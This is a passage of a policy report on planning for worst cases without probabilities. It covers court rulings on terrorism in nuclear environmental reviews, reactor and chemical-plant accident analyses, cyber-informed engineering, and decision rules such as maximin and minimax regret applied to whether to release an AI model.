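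The judges agreed that the law no longer required a worst-case analysis, but the groups had instead asked for the range of effects that an attack would be likely to have. A terrorist attack does not become a worst case just because it is improbable, or because its probability is unknown. The NRC could withhold sensitive details, but it still had to do the study and consider information that the public offered.

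The ruling supports analyzing severity alone, but only for events that pass a rough test of likelihood. The duty to study an attack applied if the risk was "not insignificant", and the judges inferred from the government's own precautions that the risk met this test. They did not need to estimate a probability because they only had to decide whether the risk passed. This approach is harder to apply to new threats, because judges cannot infer that a danger is real from precautions the government has not yet taken.

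### The study that followed

The NRC's staff completed a new study in August 2007. According to the Ninth Circuit's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011), the staff used information from police and intelligence agencies to choose "plausible" attacks, then estimated the radiation dose to the nearest resident. For the most severe, an aircraft impact and a ground assault, they expected a dose well below 5 rem, the yearly limit for American nuclear workers. They concluded that storing the fuel would have no significant effect on the environment. They also wrote that the probability of an attack could not readily be quantified but could be "qualitatively assessed to be acceptable".

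Whether a probability is acceptable depends on the harm. A 1% chance of a small leak might be acceptable when a 1% chance of having to evacuate a city would not be. So when the staff called the probability acceptable, they were judging the whole risk without giving a figure for the part they had said could not be quantified.

Mothers for Peace suspected that the staff had also used likelihood to leave out the worst attacks. The group had proposed a scenario in which an attacker sets fire to the spent fuel and its metal cladding and contaminates a wide area. It inferred from the small published doses that the staff had not counted this scenario. The staff replied that they knew about such fires and that these did not change the conclusion, but the details were secret. The group also alleged that the staff had screened attacks with a substitute for probability, an "Ease" indicator that rates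 the difficulty of sabotage by the time, complexity and technology involved. The court upheld the study in 2011. It did not rule on whether "Ease" was a substitute for probability, because the group had raised the point late and did not contest the NRC's finding that it had no good excuse for the delay.

### Courts that disagreed

New Jersey had asked the NRC to study an air attack on the Oyster Creek nuclear plant before renewing its licence for twenty years. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey and its neighbours, ruled against the state in 2009. It reasoned that an attack "requires at least two intervening events" (quoted in Lighty, 2014, *Circuit-Splitting the Atom*), a crime by somebody else and a failure by every agency responsible for preventing it, so the licence could not count as its cause. The judges took this idea of cause from the law on compensation for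 injuries. In principle, a court could apply it without judging likelihood, since a crime is somebody else's act however probable it is, but the court would then be disregarding severity as well.

Soon after this ruling, the law blog Legal Planet published the main criticism of it. *NEPA and terrorism* argues that compensation law decides who should have prevented a past harm, while an environmental study considers what might happen. The NRC does not control terrorists, but by licensing a plant it can affect which places they target and how much damage they do. If the risk is insignificant, a brief explanation would be enough. The Third Circuit's second reason for its decision was that the NRC had already considered terrorism in a general study covering all plants.

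Lighty, who was then a lawyer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), counts four appeals courts that have excluded crime or terrorism from environmental studies and only one, the Ninth Circuit, that has required agencies to consider terrorism. The NRC followed the Ninth Circuit's 2006 ruling only in that court's territory, which contained 8 of the 114 major facilities it regulated. Within weeks of losing a similar case over a laboratory for dangerous pathogens, the Department of Energy decided to cover sabotage and terrorism in all its environmental studies nationwide. After that, officials had to consider an attack on a federal laboratory in Tennessee but not one on a commercial reactor in the same state.

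The Ninth Circuit kept to its position in *San Diego Navy Broadway Complex Coalition v. United States Department of Defense* (2016). The Navy had reported no known specific threat to offices it planned to rebuild in downtown San Diego. The judges said the Navy was wrong to rely on this, because threats change constantly and what intelligence agencies know today should have no bearing on whether to consider an attack. But the judges still considered likelihood in a vaguer way, requiring the Navy to address terrorism because of the general risk in the country, the military commands on the site and its crowded surroundings. With one judge dissenting, they found the Navy's study adequate.

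In 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew all its regulations on environmental studies, including the provision on missing information that descended from the 1986 rule. This did not bring back the worst-case requirement, since the Supreme Court had found in *Robertson* that the law itself contains none. Since a 2023 amendment, the law expressly limits the required study to "reasonably foreseeable" effects. The 2025 changes did not overrule the Diablo Canyon decision, which interpreted the law and not the withdrawn regulations. But in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies on how far a study should reach, so an agency that called an attack too remote would now be harder to challenge.

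### Scenarios nobody has imagined

Judges and officials can only assess scenarios that somebody has put to them. In "Dark Speculation", a proposal for estimating AI risks, Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. They want to avoid what Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can occur. They propose continually writing new scenarios so that fewer catastrophes remain unimagined.

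In each round, an agency, which could be a government body, a nonprofit or an insurer, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, such as a terrorist using an AI model to find a nerve agent and releasing it on the New York subway. Underwriters who did not write the story estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The agency multiplies the two figures, adds the product to the expected losses from other events and publishes the result.

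Suppose the underwriters give a scenario a 0.1% chance a year and a loss of $500 billion. Its expected cost is $500 million a year. If analysts who skipped the exercise would have had a 20% chance of thinking of the scenario anyway, they would on average leave out 80% of that cost, or $400 million. Carpenter and colleagues write this error as:

(π − 1) × λ × ξ

Here π is the chance of thinking of the scenario without the exercise, λ is its yearly rate and ξ is its average loss.

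Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to restrain both. Writers can describe a terrible event without having to defend its probability, and underwriters who find the story far-fetched can give it a rate close to zero. The stories can also show where someone could have stopped the attack. In the subway example, a suspicious request to the AI model could prompt the authorities to check laboratories for the materials.

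The formula measures analysts' error against the underwriters' estimates, so it does not show that the exercise brings analysts closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the errors in the underwriters' loss estimates average out to zero. They also assume that catastrophes arrive at a steady rate, though they note that attacks may cluster after somebody discovers a new technique. For AI-enabled attacks, underwriters have no history of claims from which to estimate a rate. Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that writers may favour dramatic or familiar stories, that malicious people could learn from these stories, and that an AI system trying to cause harm might choose something nobody had written about.

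The details that let insurers estimate their losses from the US Treasury's Atlanta bomb scenario also make the probability of that exact attack practically zero. Underwriters need the probability of any similar attack, and would have to decide what counts as similar. Detailed scenarios are therefore better suited to estimating severity than likelihood. But when severity is the only consideration, there is no reason to choose one scenario over a worse one. Carpenter and colleagues warn against regulating as strictly as possible just because somebody has imagined the end of the world.

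### Unstated probabilities

An analyst can estimate the severity of a specified event without judging how likely it is, but identifying the worst case worth considering requires such a judgement, even if no probability is stated. For example, "If this virus spread, it would kill 60 million people" contains no judgement about the chance of a release. But "Planners should prepare for 60 million deaths" implies that a release is likely enough to prepare for and that an outbreak killing a billion people is not.

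The unstated cutoff for which events are too unlikely to count can change a worst-case estimate more than the details of the model. Researchers have fitted log-normal and power-law curves to historical epidemics. If a "reasonable" worst case leaves out the deadliest 3% of epidemics, its toll is below 100 million deaths on the log-normal curve and between 100 million and a billion on the power law. If it leaves out only the deadliest 1%, the toll is between 100 million and a billion on the log-normal curve and above a billion on the power law. Planners could publish the percentage they used so that readers could see how the toll changes with a different one.

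Those percentages describe epidemics that have already begun, for which there are at least historical records. Whether anybody will release an engineered virus is harder to estimate, but a rough test like the Ninth Circuit's requires much less agreement than a forecast does. The middle half of the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed differed by a factor of 200 on the chance of a large outbreak in 2028, yet every one of them put it above one in 100,000.

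## How have engineers planned for worst cases without probabilities?

Engineers often have to protect people against accidents that have never happened. In the 1950s no company had run a nuclear power plant long enough to know how often one would fail, and chemical companies still have few records of the worst accidents they could have. Regulators of both industries chose a severe accident, calculated the harm it would do, and required protection against it. Engineers at an American government laboratory have since applied similar reasoning to cyberattacks.

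### The first estimate of a reactor disaster

In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, published a study of the worst accident that could happen at a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat. Congress had requested the study, known as WASH-740, while preparing a law on who would pay for a nuclear accident. In the worst case, the reactor loses its cooling water, the emergency cooling fails, and so does the containment building that should trap the radioactive material. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) gives the estimated toll as 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* adds 43,000 injuries.

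The researchers also asked experts how likely such an accident was. Some refused to give a number because they thought it would be meaningless for something so uncertain. Others gave one, and all agreed that the probability was "exceedingly low". The AEC put it at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

Opponents of nuclear power quoted the 3,400 deaths for years. If each reactor had a one-in-a-million chance of such an accident each year, the expected toll was about one death per reactor every 300 years, but the AEC could not prove that rate. When it updated the study in 1965, larger reactors raised the worst case to 45,000 deaths. From the limited operating record, a contractor could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year among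 1,000 reactors. A second estimate put the chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's staff thought both estimates were useless, and the agency kept the update from the public until 1973.

### The maximum credible accident

The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to decide how far reactors should be from people's homes. Companies applying to build one described what they considered the worst credible accident and calculated the resulting radiation doses, but they made such different assumptions that officials could hardly compare the results. In 1962 the AEC issued a siting rule with dose limits. *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues, 1962), a manual published with the rule, explained how to turn those limits into distances.

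DiNunno and colleagues define the maximum credible accident as one whose potential hazard no other credible accident would exceed during the life of the plant. For a water-cooled reactor, they calculated the distances as follows:

1. A major cooling pipe breaks completely, the water boils away and the fuel melts.
2. All of the reactor's radioactive noble gases, half of its iodine and 1% of its solid radioactive material escape into the containment building.
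3. Half of the escaped iodine sticks to surfaces. The building stays intact but leaks 0.1% of its contents a day.
4. A wind of one metre per second carries the leak in a single direction, in calm weather that disperses it slowly.
5. The analyst finds the distance at which a person would receive 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid, the gland that absorbs iodine.

The company had to control an exclusion area around the plant, large enough that a person could spend two hours at its edge and stay within the limits. A low-population zone surrounded this area and had to be large enough that a person at its outer edge would stay within the limits while the whole radioactive cloud passed. The nearest town of substantial size had to be at least a third farther from the plant than the zone's outer edge.

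| Reactor's heat output | Edge of exclusion area | Edge of low-population zone | Nearest population centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts | 0.25 miles | 2.2 miles | 2.9 miles |
| 500 megawatts | 0.43 miles | 6.5 miles | 8.7 miles |
| 1,500 megawatts | 0.88 miles | 13.3 miles | 17.7 miles |

These distances depend heavily on the containment building. A 500-megawatt reactor contains about 12.6 million curies of iodine-131. The calculation assumes that 3.1 million of these end up in the building's air, but only about 36,000 leak out, because the building leaks slowly and iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days. If the containment failed at the start, the release of iodine-131 could be nearly 90 times larger.

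Most of the other assumptions were deliberately pessimistic. Changes in wind direction, for example, could cut the dose by a factor of 2 to 50. DiNunno and colleagues described the distances as roughly reflecting the AEC's existing practice and did not claim that they came from physics alone. A few plants that the AEC had already considered did not meet them. Consolidated Edison's reactor near New York had a calculated exclusion distance of 0.48 miles but an actual distance of 0.30 miles.

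Likelihood affected the rule in two ways. First, a containment failure was not considered "credible", so the main calculation ignored it. The AEC addressed that accident separately, by setting a distance to the nearest town. According to AEC records quoted in *10 CFR 2.802 Petition for rulemaking Accident Dose Criteria* (Parillo, 2019), an earlier draft based this distance on a sudden, uncontained release that would give people at the edge of the city a dose fatal to half of them. Second, the dose limits depended on how rare officials believed accidents were. The AEC's staff called the limits "necessarily arbitrary" because they could not closely define the probability of an accident or the number of people exposed.

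The rule allowed the AEC to license reactors without estimating how often they would fail, and gave companies a reason to build containments that leaked very little. It also made early guesses hard to change. The AEC's advisory committee on safety had warned in 1960 that official numbers could hold back the search for better ones. The AEC meant the rule to be temporary, but more than thirty years later the 1962 release assumptions were still part of the design basis for operating reactors, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1998) acknowledged. In 2019 Parillo, an engineer at the agency, was still asking it to revise the 25-rem limit. By then plants had to be designed so that control-room operators would receive no more than 5 rem over a whole accident, while a person at the fence could receive 25 rem in two hours.

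### Design-basis accidents

Engineers also used severe accidents to design nuclear plants. A design-basis accident is one that a plant's safety systems must be able to control without undue harm to the public. The best-known example is a large pipe break, and engineers sized the emergency cooling pumps to cope with it. They also added margins and backup systems to allow for what they didn't know.

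In 1966 advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission realised that a molten core in one of the larger new reactors might melt through the reactor vessel and breach the containment. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later said that engineers had until then counted on containment to keep the consequences of even the worst accident at zero. After 1966 they had to argue that a disaster was possible but extremely improbable.

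Instead of requiring stronger containments, the AEC accepted the industry's proposal to make emergency cooling so reliable that a meltdown would no longer be credible, and moved research money from molten cores to cooling tests. Planners no longer had to prepare for a meltdown, though one would have been just as severe as before. This position depended on the probability of a meltdown, which nobody had calculated.

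Estimates of a related failure show how little basis such judgements had. General Electric put the chance that a reactor's emergency shutdown system would fail when needed at about one in 400 trillion, while the AEC's staff put it at one in 1,000. The staff also adopted an informal goal of no more than one major accident per million reactor-years, a rate that operating experience could not confirm for generations.

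### What the large pipe break left out

In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate both the consequences and the probabilities of reactor accidents. His study, WASH-1400, eventually cost several million dollars and employed nearly 60 experts. AEC leaders hoped it would show that the frightening accidents described in WASH-740 were almost impossible.

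Rasmussen's team could not estimate the chance of a disaster by counting past ones, so it counted failures of valves, pumps and other parts and worked out which combinations would cause a disaster. A diagram called a fault tree shows these combinations. Suppose a cooling system stops if both of its pumps fail, or if the power supply they share fails. If each pump has a 1% chance of failing when needed, independently of the other, the chance that both fail is 0.01%. If the power supply has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that the cooling system stops is about 0.11%. Nearly all of that comes from the power supply, so adding a third pump would barely reduce it.

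The draft of the study, published in 1974, put the probability of a serious accident at about one in 17,000 per reactor per year, some 60 times higher than the one in a million that officials had assumed. Large pipe breaks contributed little to the risk, most of which came from small leaks, human error and single causes that disabled several systems at once. A ranking by severity puts a large pipe break above a small leak, although the leak may be more dangerous overall if it happens more often and the plant is less ready for it.

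A commenter on the draft siting rule had made a similar point in 1961, according to a file held by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commenter argued that, at least for engineering test reactors, milder, more likely accidents seemed more important to the choice of site, and that the decision should not rest solely on the worst accident.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain that it greatly understated the uncertainty in them. They still considered the method sound, and complained that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, had not made enough use of the study's findings about small leaks and human error in its research and regulation. In January 1979 the commission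 announced that it did not regard the study's overall estimate of risk as reliable.

### Three Mile Island

Two months later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped through it. The operators misread the situation and turned off the emergency cooling. More than 100 alarms sounded within minutes. No instrument directly showed that the cooling water was turning to steam, and part of the core melted.

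Three Mile Island's designers had prepared thoroughly for a much larger leak than the one that occurred. A large pipe break develops so fast that automatic equipment has to handle it, whereas a small leak gives people time to make mistakes. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island blamed a preoccupation with large breaks and the belief that a plant able to survive them need not worry about lesser accidents, and called this "the tragedy of Three Mile Island".

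The President's Commission also found that a small leak could cause harm that the analysis of a large one had ruled out. During licensing, the company and the regulators had agreed that hydrogen would not build up significantly for weeks after a large break. At Three Mile Island, enough hydrogen formed in the first ten hours to burn or explode inside the containment, raising the pressure there by 28 pounds per square inch.

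One of the commissioners, Thomas Pigford, pointed out in *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford* that engineers had analysed and predicted this kind of accident beforehand. WASH-1400 discussed a relief valve that failed to close and said that operators would have to act to prevent a meltdown. A staff paper for the commission, *TMI-2 Reports Summary* (1979), calculated that WASH-1400's best estimates gave a 13% chance of an accident by the time this one happened. The staff criticised the regulators for focusing on large breaks anyway.

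Planning for the worst case still protected the public. The containment building held and kept almost all of the radioactive iodine inside, so people living nearby received very small doses. A building designed for a severe accident can also contain many smaller ones, even if nobody has analysed them. Designing alarms, instruments and operator training for a severe accident does not cover smaller ones in the same way, because the right action in one accident may be wrong in another.

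After the accident, regulators used the methods of WASH-1400 much more. They examined the reliability of backup water pumps at every commercial reactor in the country, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now says probabilistic risk assessment plays a major role in its work. It uses the results alongside engineering judgement, and its rules still include design-basis accidents.

### Worst-case releases from chemical plants

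In 1990, six years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, Congress ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate chemical accidents. The EPA's Risk Management Program, issued in 1996, applies to plants that hold more than a set amount of certain toxic or flammable substances. Their owners must calculate how far away a worst-case release would cause harm and how many people live within that distance, but they do not have to estimate how often such a release would happen.

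Under the rule, the owner must assume that the plant loses the contents of its largest vessel or pipe and that a toxic gas escapes over ten minutes. A rail car holding 90 tons of chlorine would release 9 tons a minute. The wind is assumed to blow at 1.5 metres per second in stable air, so the cloud disperses slowly. The owner may count on a wall that holds back a spill, but not on sprinklers or shut-off valves, which need power or people to work. Harm extends to the distance at which most people could breathe the gas for an hour without serious or lasting injury.

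For a flammable gas, the owner can use a formula based on the explosive TNT:

distance in metres = 17 × (0.1 × W × h)^(1/3)

Here W is the weight of the gas in kilograms, h is its energy per kilogram divided by that of TNT, and 0.1 is the share of the energy assumed to go into the blast. The result is the distance at which the blast pressure falls to one pound per square inch, enough to break windows and damage houses. Propane has an h of about 9.9, so a 45-tonne tank gives a distance of about 600 metres. A tank ten times larger gives about 1,300 metres, because the distance grows with the cube root of the weight.

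Owners must also describe an alternative release that is more likely than the worst case but would usually still reach beyond the plant's boundary. They can assume ordinary weather and working safety equipment. If a valve closed after one tonne of propane had escaped, the same formula would give a distance of about 170 metres. Firefighters can use this figure to plan for a more likely accident. To choose this scenario, owners must judge that one accident is more likely than another, which is much easier than estimating the probability of either.

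The calculation gives a company credit for storing less of a dangerous chemical or replacing it. After the attacks of September 2001, the Blue Plains sewage plant in Washington, DC, quickly replaced the tons of chlorine it had kept in rail cars with a safer disinfectant. People could tell that this made the city safer even though they didn't know the odds of an attack.

However, better maintenance and training do not change the worst-case distance, even if they make a release far less likely. Assuming that only one vessel fails is also a judgement about likelihood. That assumption is reasonable for accidents, but a saboteur could open several vessels. Officials feared that terrorists would use the published estimates to choose targets, and in 1999 Congress restricted public access to them. The program still doesn't require companies to estimate how often a release would happen.

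### Safety distances in Europe

European law requires governments to consider chemical accidents when they decide what people may build near a plant, but lets each country choose how. Germany has traditionally based the distance between plants and other buildings on the severity of a chosen accident. The Netherlands bases its main limit on risk, and generally does not allow homes where somebody who was always present would have more than a one-in-a-million chance a year of dying from an accident at the plant.

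These approaches can give very different answers for the same site. If planners measure severity with the American formula, a 45-tonne propane tank needs a 600-metre radius, more than a square kilometre of land. Dutch guidance has put the chance that a pressurised tank suddenly bursts at one in two million a year. At that rate, the risk from a burst would be below the Dutch limit even for somebody living beside the tank, so the worst accident alone would not require any distance. Smaller leaks and road deliveries would determine how far away the houses had to be.

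With ten such tanks, each failing independently, the chance of a burst rises to five in a million a year. Homes would then have to be far enough away that a burst would have less than a 20% chance of killing a resident. The severity-based distance would still be 600 metres, since it depends only on the largest tank. A severity rule can therefore take land out of use to protect against a very rare accident, and can also miss the added danger of having many tanks on one site.

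The weakness of the Dutch approach is that it depends on failure rates. If tanks burst ten times as often as the guidance assumed, a single tank would require a safety distance. Around 2000, in a European project called ASSURANCE, teams from several countries separately analysed the same ammonia storage site. Their estimates of how often the same accidents would happen differed by orders of magnitude, even though records exist for such ordinary industrial equipment.

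Countries that planned by severity and countries that planned by probability have since borrowed from each other. After an explosion at a fertiliser factory in Toulouse killed 31 people in 2001, France, which had relied on severity, passed a law that brought probability into its planning around chemical plants. In 2024 the Netherlands kept its one-in-a-million limit and added zones based on how far a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could harm people indoors.

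### Removing the worst outcome of a cyberattack

Engineers can try to measure the long-run rate of tank failures, but sabotage by hackers has been too rare, and attackers adapt too much, for a rate to be very informative. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that works on nuclear energy and infrastructure, developed a method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering that does not use a rate. Engineers using this method assume that a skilled and determined attacker will get into the computers, and ask what that attacker could then destroy.

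The laboratory's 2007 Aurora test showed the kind of damage they had in mind. Researchers sent commands that disconnected a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator from the grid and reconnected it while the two were out of step. The mismatch wrenched the machine until it broke. The commands were valid, so software that looked only for broken or unauthorised ones might not have stopped them.

The method has four steps. First, a company's managers and engineers list the events that would stop it from doing its essential work. They score each one on criteria such as the area affected, the length of the interruption, the cost and the danger to life, and keep the few with the highest scores. Next, they map everything those events depend on, including equipment, software, suppliers and the people with access. They then plan an attack as an attacker would, identifying the information and access it requires.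 Finally, they change the system so that the attack fails even if the attacker controls the computers.

For a generator, the last step could mean fitting a protective relay that blocks out-of-step connections and can't be reprogrammed over a network. A chemical company could fit a mechanical valve that opens at a set pressure whatever the control software does. Either device works equally well against a state agency, a criminal group or an AI system, so the owner doesn't have to predict which will attack or how AI will change the number of attempts. If the relay prevents damage that would take months to repair, an attack might cause an outage of only hours.

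The engineers still consider likelihood in a limited way. They check that an attacker could obtain the access and information needed for sabotage, and they decide how much skill to assume the attacker has, but they don't estimate whether anybody will try it.

The method takes a lot of senior engineers' time, so companies apply it to only a few events. Fixed hardware can also prevent them from adjusting equipment remotely. And concentrating on the worst events risks repeating the mistake that preceded Three Mile Island. In May 2021 criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American east coast. They did not sabotage the pipeline itself, but the company shut it down for several days as a precaution, and petrol stations ran dry. An analysis limited to ways of wrecking pumps could have missed this risk.

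The laboratory tested the method with the utility Florida Power & Light. Because few companies suffer serious sabotage, there is too little evidence to measure how much harm the method has prevented. It still does not include a yearly probability of attack, though a company could combine it with estimates like those in SaferAI's cyber risk models to decide how much to spend.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, compared five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates of probability. They want AI developers to do the same, but note that developers cannot yet give such guarantees about an AI model, because its behaviour comes from training and is not designed part by part. For now, a company can therefore guarantee more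 about the generator than about the AI model that might attack it.

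## Which decision rules need no probabilities?

A company has to decide whether to release an AI model even if it can't guarantee how the model will behave or estimate how likely somebody is to misuse it. Statisticians and economists have proposed several rules for such choices that don't require probabilities. To use them, a decision-maker lists the options and the possible states of the world, then writes down the loss for each combination.

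Sometimes one option is best whatever happens, and no decision rule is necessary. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) gives the example of a cybersecurity regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Regulators should adopt it even if they can't say where in that range the benefits will fall. The rules are for cases in which the best option depends on what happens.

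### Four rules on one table

Suppose a developer could earn $40 billion from a new AI model, but somebody might use it in an attack. If the developer releases the model unprotected, an attack would do $100 billion of damage. Safeguards cost $0.2 billion and would halve the damage. Withholding the model makes the attack impossible but gives up the $40 billion, whether or not anybody would have attacked. If the developer counts harm to the public as its own, its losses in billions of dollars are:

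| Option | No attack | Attack | Average of the two | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release unprotected | 0 | 100 | 50 | 60 |
| Release with safeguards | 0.2 | 50.2 | 25.2 | 10.2 |
| Withhold | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald set out in a 1950 book, selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The name means maximising the minimum. The worst losses here are 100, 50.2 and 40, so a developer who follows maximin withholds the model, which limits the loss to 40.

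Leonard Savage, another statistician, proposed minimax regret in 1951. Regret is the difference between the loss from a decision and the smallest possible loss in the same state. Without an attack, the smallest possible loss is $0, so withholding the model has a regret of $40 billion. With an attack, the smallest possible loss is $40 billion, so the regret is $60 billion for an unprotected release and $10.2 billion for a release with safeguards. Adding safeguards has the smallest maximum regret.

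The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested in the same year that people should take a weighted average of each option's best and worst outcomes:

score = a × best + (1 − a) × worst

The weight *a* runs from 0 to 1 and expresses how optimistic the decision-maker is. At 0 the rule is maximin. At 0.5 the average loss is 50 for unprotected release, 25.2 for release with safeguards and 40 for withholding the model, so the developer adds safeguards. The developer would withhold the model only if the weight on the worst case, 1 − *a*, were above 79.6%, and would release it unprotected only if that weight were below 0.4%. An attack is the worst case for both kinds of release, so this weight has the same effect on the calculation as a probability of attack. A developer who chooses 50% for lack of a better number is therefore acting as if an attack were as likely as not.

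Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1774 rule treats all states as equally likely and selects the option with the best average. With two states, this gives the same averages as Hurwicz's rule with equal weights, and the developer again adds safeguards.

### How small changes alter the answer

Suppose the developer learns that the chance of an attack is one in a billion. The expected damage from an unprotected release is then $100. The worst losses haven't changed, so under maximin the developer still gives up $40 billion. Under minimax regret, the developer still spends $200 million on safeguards that lower the expected damage by $50. Defenders reply that these rules apply only when the probability is unknown.

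Maximin also ignores the cost of a slightly better worst case. If safeguards limited the loss from an attack to $40.1 billion, the developer would still withhold the model, giving up $39.8 billion in the no-attack state to save $0.1 billion in the attack state.

The choice under minimax regret can depend on an option that nobody would choose. Suppose the developer could also withhold the model and buy $50 billion of medical supplies, which would be worthless without an attack but would sell for $85 billion after one. This option loses 90 without an attack and 5 with one. The smallest possible loss in an attack falls from 40 to 5, so the regrets in that state rise to 95 for an unprotected release, 45.2 for safeguards and 35 for withholding. The largest regrets across both states are now 95 for an unprotected release, 45.2 for safeguards, 40 for withholding alone and 90 for withholding with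 medical supplies. The developer therefore switches from adding safeguards to withholding alone, although its losses from both have not changed.

Laplace's rule can lead to different decisions on the same facts, depending on how the developer divides up the states. If the developer lists biological, chemical, cyber and radiological attacks separately and gives them the same losses, four of the five states are attacks, and the probability the rule assigns to an attack rises from 50% to 80%. The average loss with safeguards is then 40.2, and the developer withholds the model. Dividing "no attack" into 250 cases would instead lead to an unprotected release.

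### What the theorems rule out

The mathematician John Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, a paper that appeared in a collection in 1954, compared the rules by asking which reasonable conditions each one meets. All four rules ignore the names of the states, and all of them rank an option higher if it is better in every state. They differ on other conditions:

| Condition | Maximin | Minimax regret | Hurwicz | Laplace |
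|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an option does not change the ranking of the others | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Splitting a state into two identical ones changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adding the same loss to every option in one state changes nothing | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Maximin violates the last condition, which seems reasonable because a loss that the developer can't avoid should not affect the choice. Suppose the developer would lose a further $100 billion in the no-attack state whatever it did. The worst losses would then be $100 billion for an unprotected release, $100.2 billion for a release with safeguards and $140 billion for withholding, so maximin would switch from the most cautious option to the least cautious.

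No rule can meet all three conditions in the table and also produce a consistent ranking, ignore the names of states, and rank an option higher if it is better in every state. *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (Maskin, 1979) restates Milnor's theorems, which show that Laplace's rule is the only one that meets these other requirements and the first and last conditions in the table, but it fails the middle one.

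If a decision-maker instead insists that splitting states must not change the ranking, and that small changes in the losses must not cause sudden jumps in it, Hurwicz's rule is the only one left that doesn't depend on the scale's units or zero point. Replacing the requirement about units and zero point with a hedging requirement, that a half-and-half mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either, leaves only maximin. Suppose one option has losses of 100, 100 and 0 in three states and another has losses of 100, 0 and 100. They are equally good because they differ only in which state is which, so their mixture, with losses of 100, 50 and 50, must be at least as good. Repeating the step with 50 in place of 0 gives losses of 100, 75 and 75, and further repeats move the losses toward 100 in every state. The ranking therefore depends only on each option's worst case.

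Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz reached a broader result in 1972. In *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, they describe complete ignorance as having no prior information that singles out any state, and they do not assume a fixed list of states. They proved that a ranking of options depends only on each option's best and worst outcomes if the ranking is consistent, ignores the names of states, does not change when a state is split, and never penalises an option for doing at least as well as another in every state.

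*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified proof, and Gustafsson (named below) uses nearly the same steps. Take two options that each lose 0 in one state and 100 in the other, but in opposite states, and then split the second state in two:

| Option | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
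| C | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Before state 2 is split, A and B differ only in which state has the loss of 100, so they are equally good, and splitting state 2 can't change that. B and C each lose 100 in one state and nothing in the other two, so they are also equally good. So A and C are equally good, even though A loses 100 in state 2a and C loses nothing there. Any option that loses 0 in state 1, 100 in state 2b and between 0 and 100 in state 2a lies between A and C, so it ranks equal to both.

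For AI safeguards, this result is worse than it first appears. The table so far assumed that safeguards halve the damage from an attack, but many real ones, such as refusing dangerous requests, stop some attacks and leave the rest as harmful as before. Dividing the attacks accordingly gives:

| Option | No attack | Attack that safeguards would stop | Attack that they would not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
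| Release unprotected | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Release with safeguards | 0.2 | 0.2 | 100.2 |

Safeguards make both the best and the worst outcome $0.2 billion worse. Every rule that meets Arrow and Hurwicz's conditions therefore ranks unprotected release at least as high as release with safeguards, and maximin and Hurwicz's rule rank it strictly higher, even if the safeguards would stop 99 attacks in 100. Minimax regret avoids this mistake because the developer compares the options within each state. The largest regret is $0.2 billion with safeguards and $99.8 billion without them.

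Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, draws a different lesson from the same steps. Most people would say that C is better than A, because it is never worse and sometimes better. But the principle behind that judgment contradicts the others used in the proof, so Gustafsson concludes that every plausible rule must depend on how people divide up the states. The usual objection to Laplace's rule then applies to its plausible rivals too. Leximin, which breaks ties in maximin by comparing second-worst outcomes, correctly ranks C above A, but it also ranks B above A if someone splits the second state.

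The result depends on its principles, and Wolfgang Schwarz, another philosopher, notes that people have disputed several of them. For example, a polite guest who never takes the largest slice of cake will choose a small slice over a medium one, but will choose the medium one if there is also a large slice. The guest's change of choice is not irrational, but it is harder to justify the developer changing its choice when the medical supplies are added, since they give it no new information about safeguards or withholding.

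Gustafsson suggests that two states should count as different whenever some possible option would have different outcomes in them. That would stop people from dividing states arbitrarily, but Gustafsson accepts that it would probably produce an enormous number of states. For an AI developer, deciding how many kinds of attack to list would still be a large part of the decision.

### The dispute over maximin

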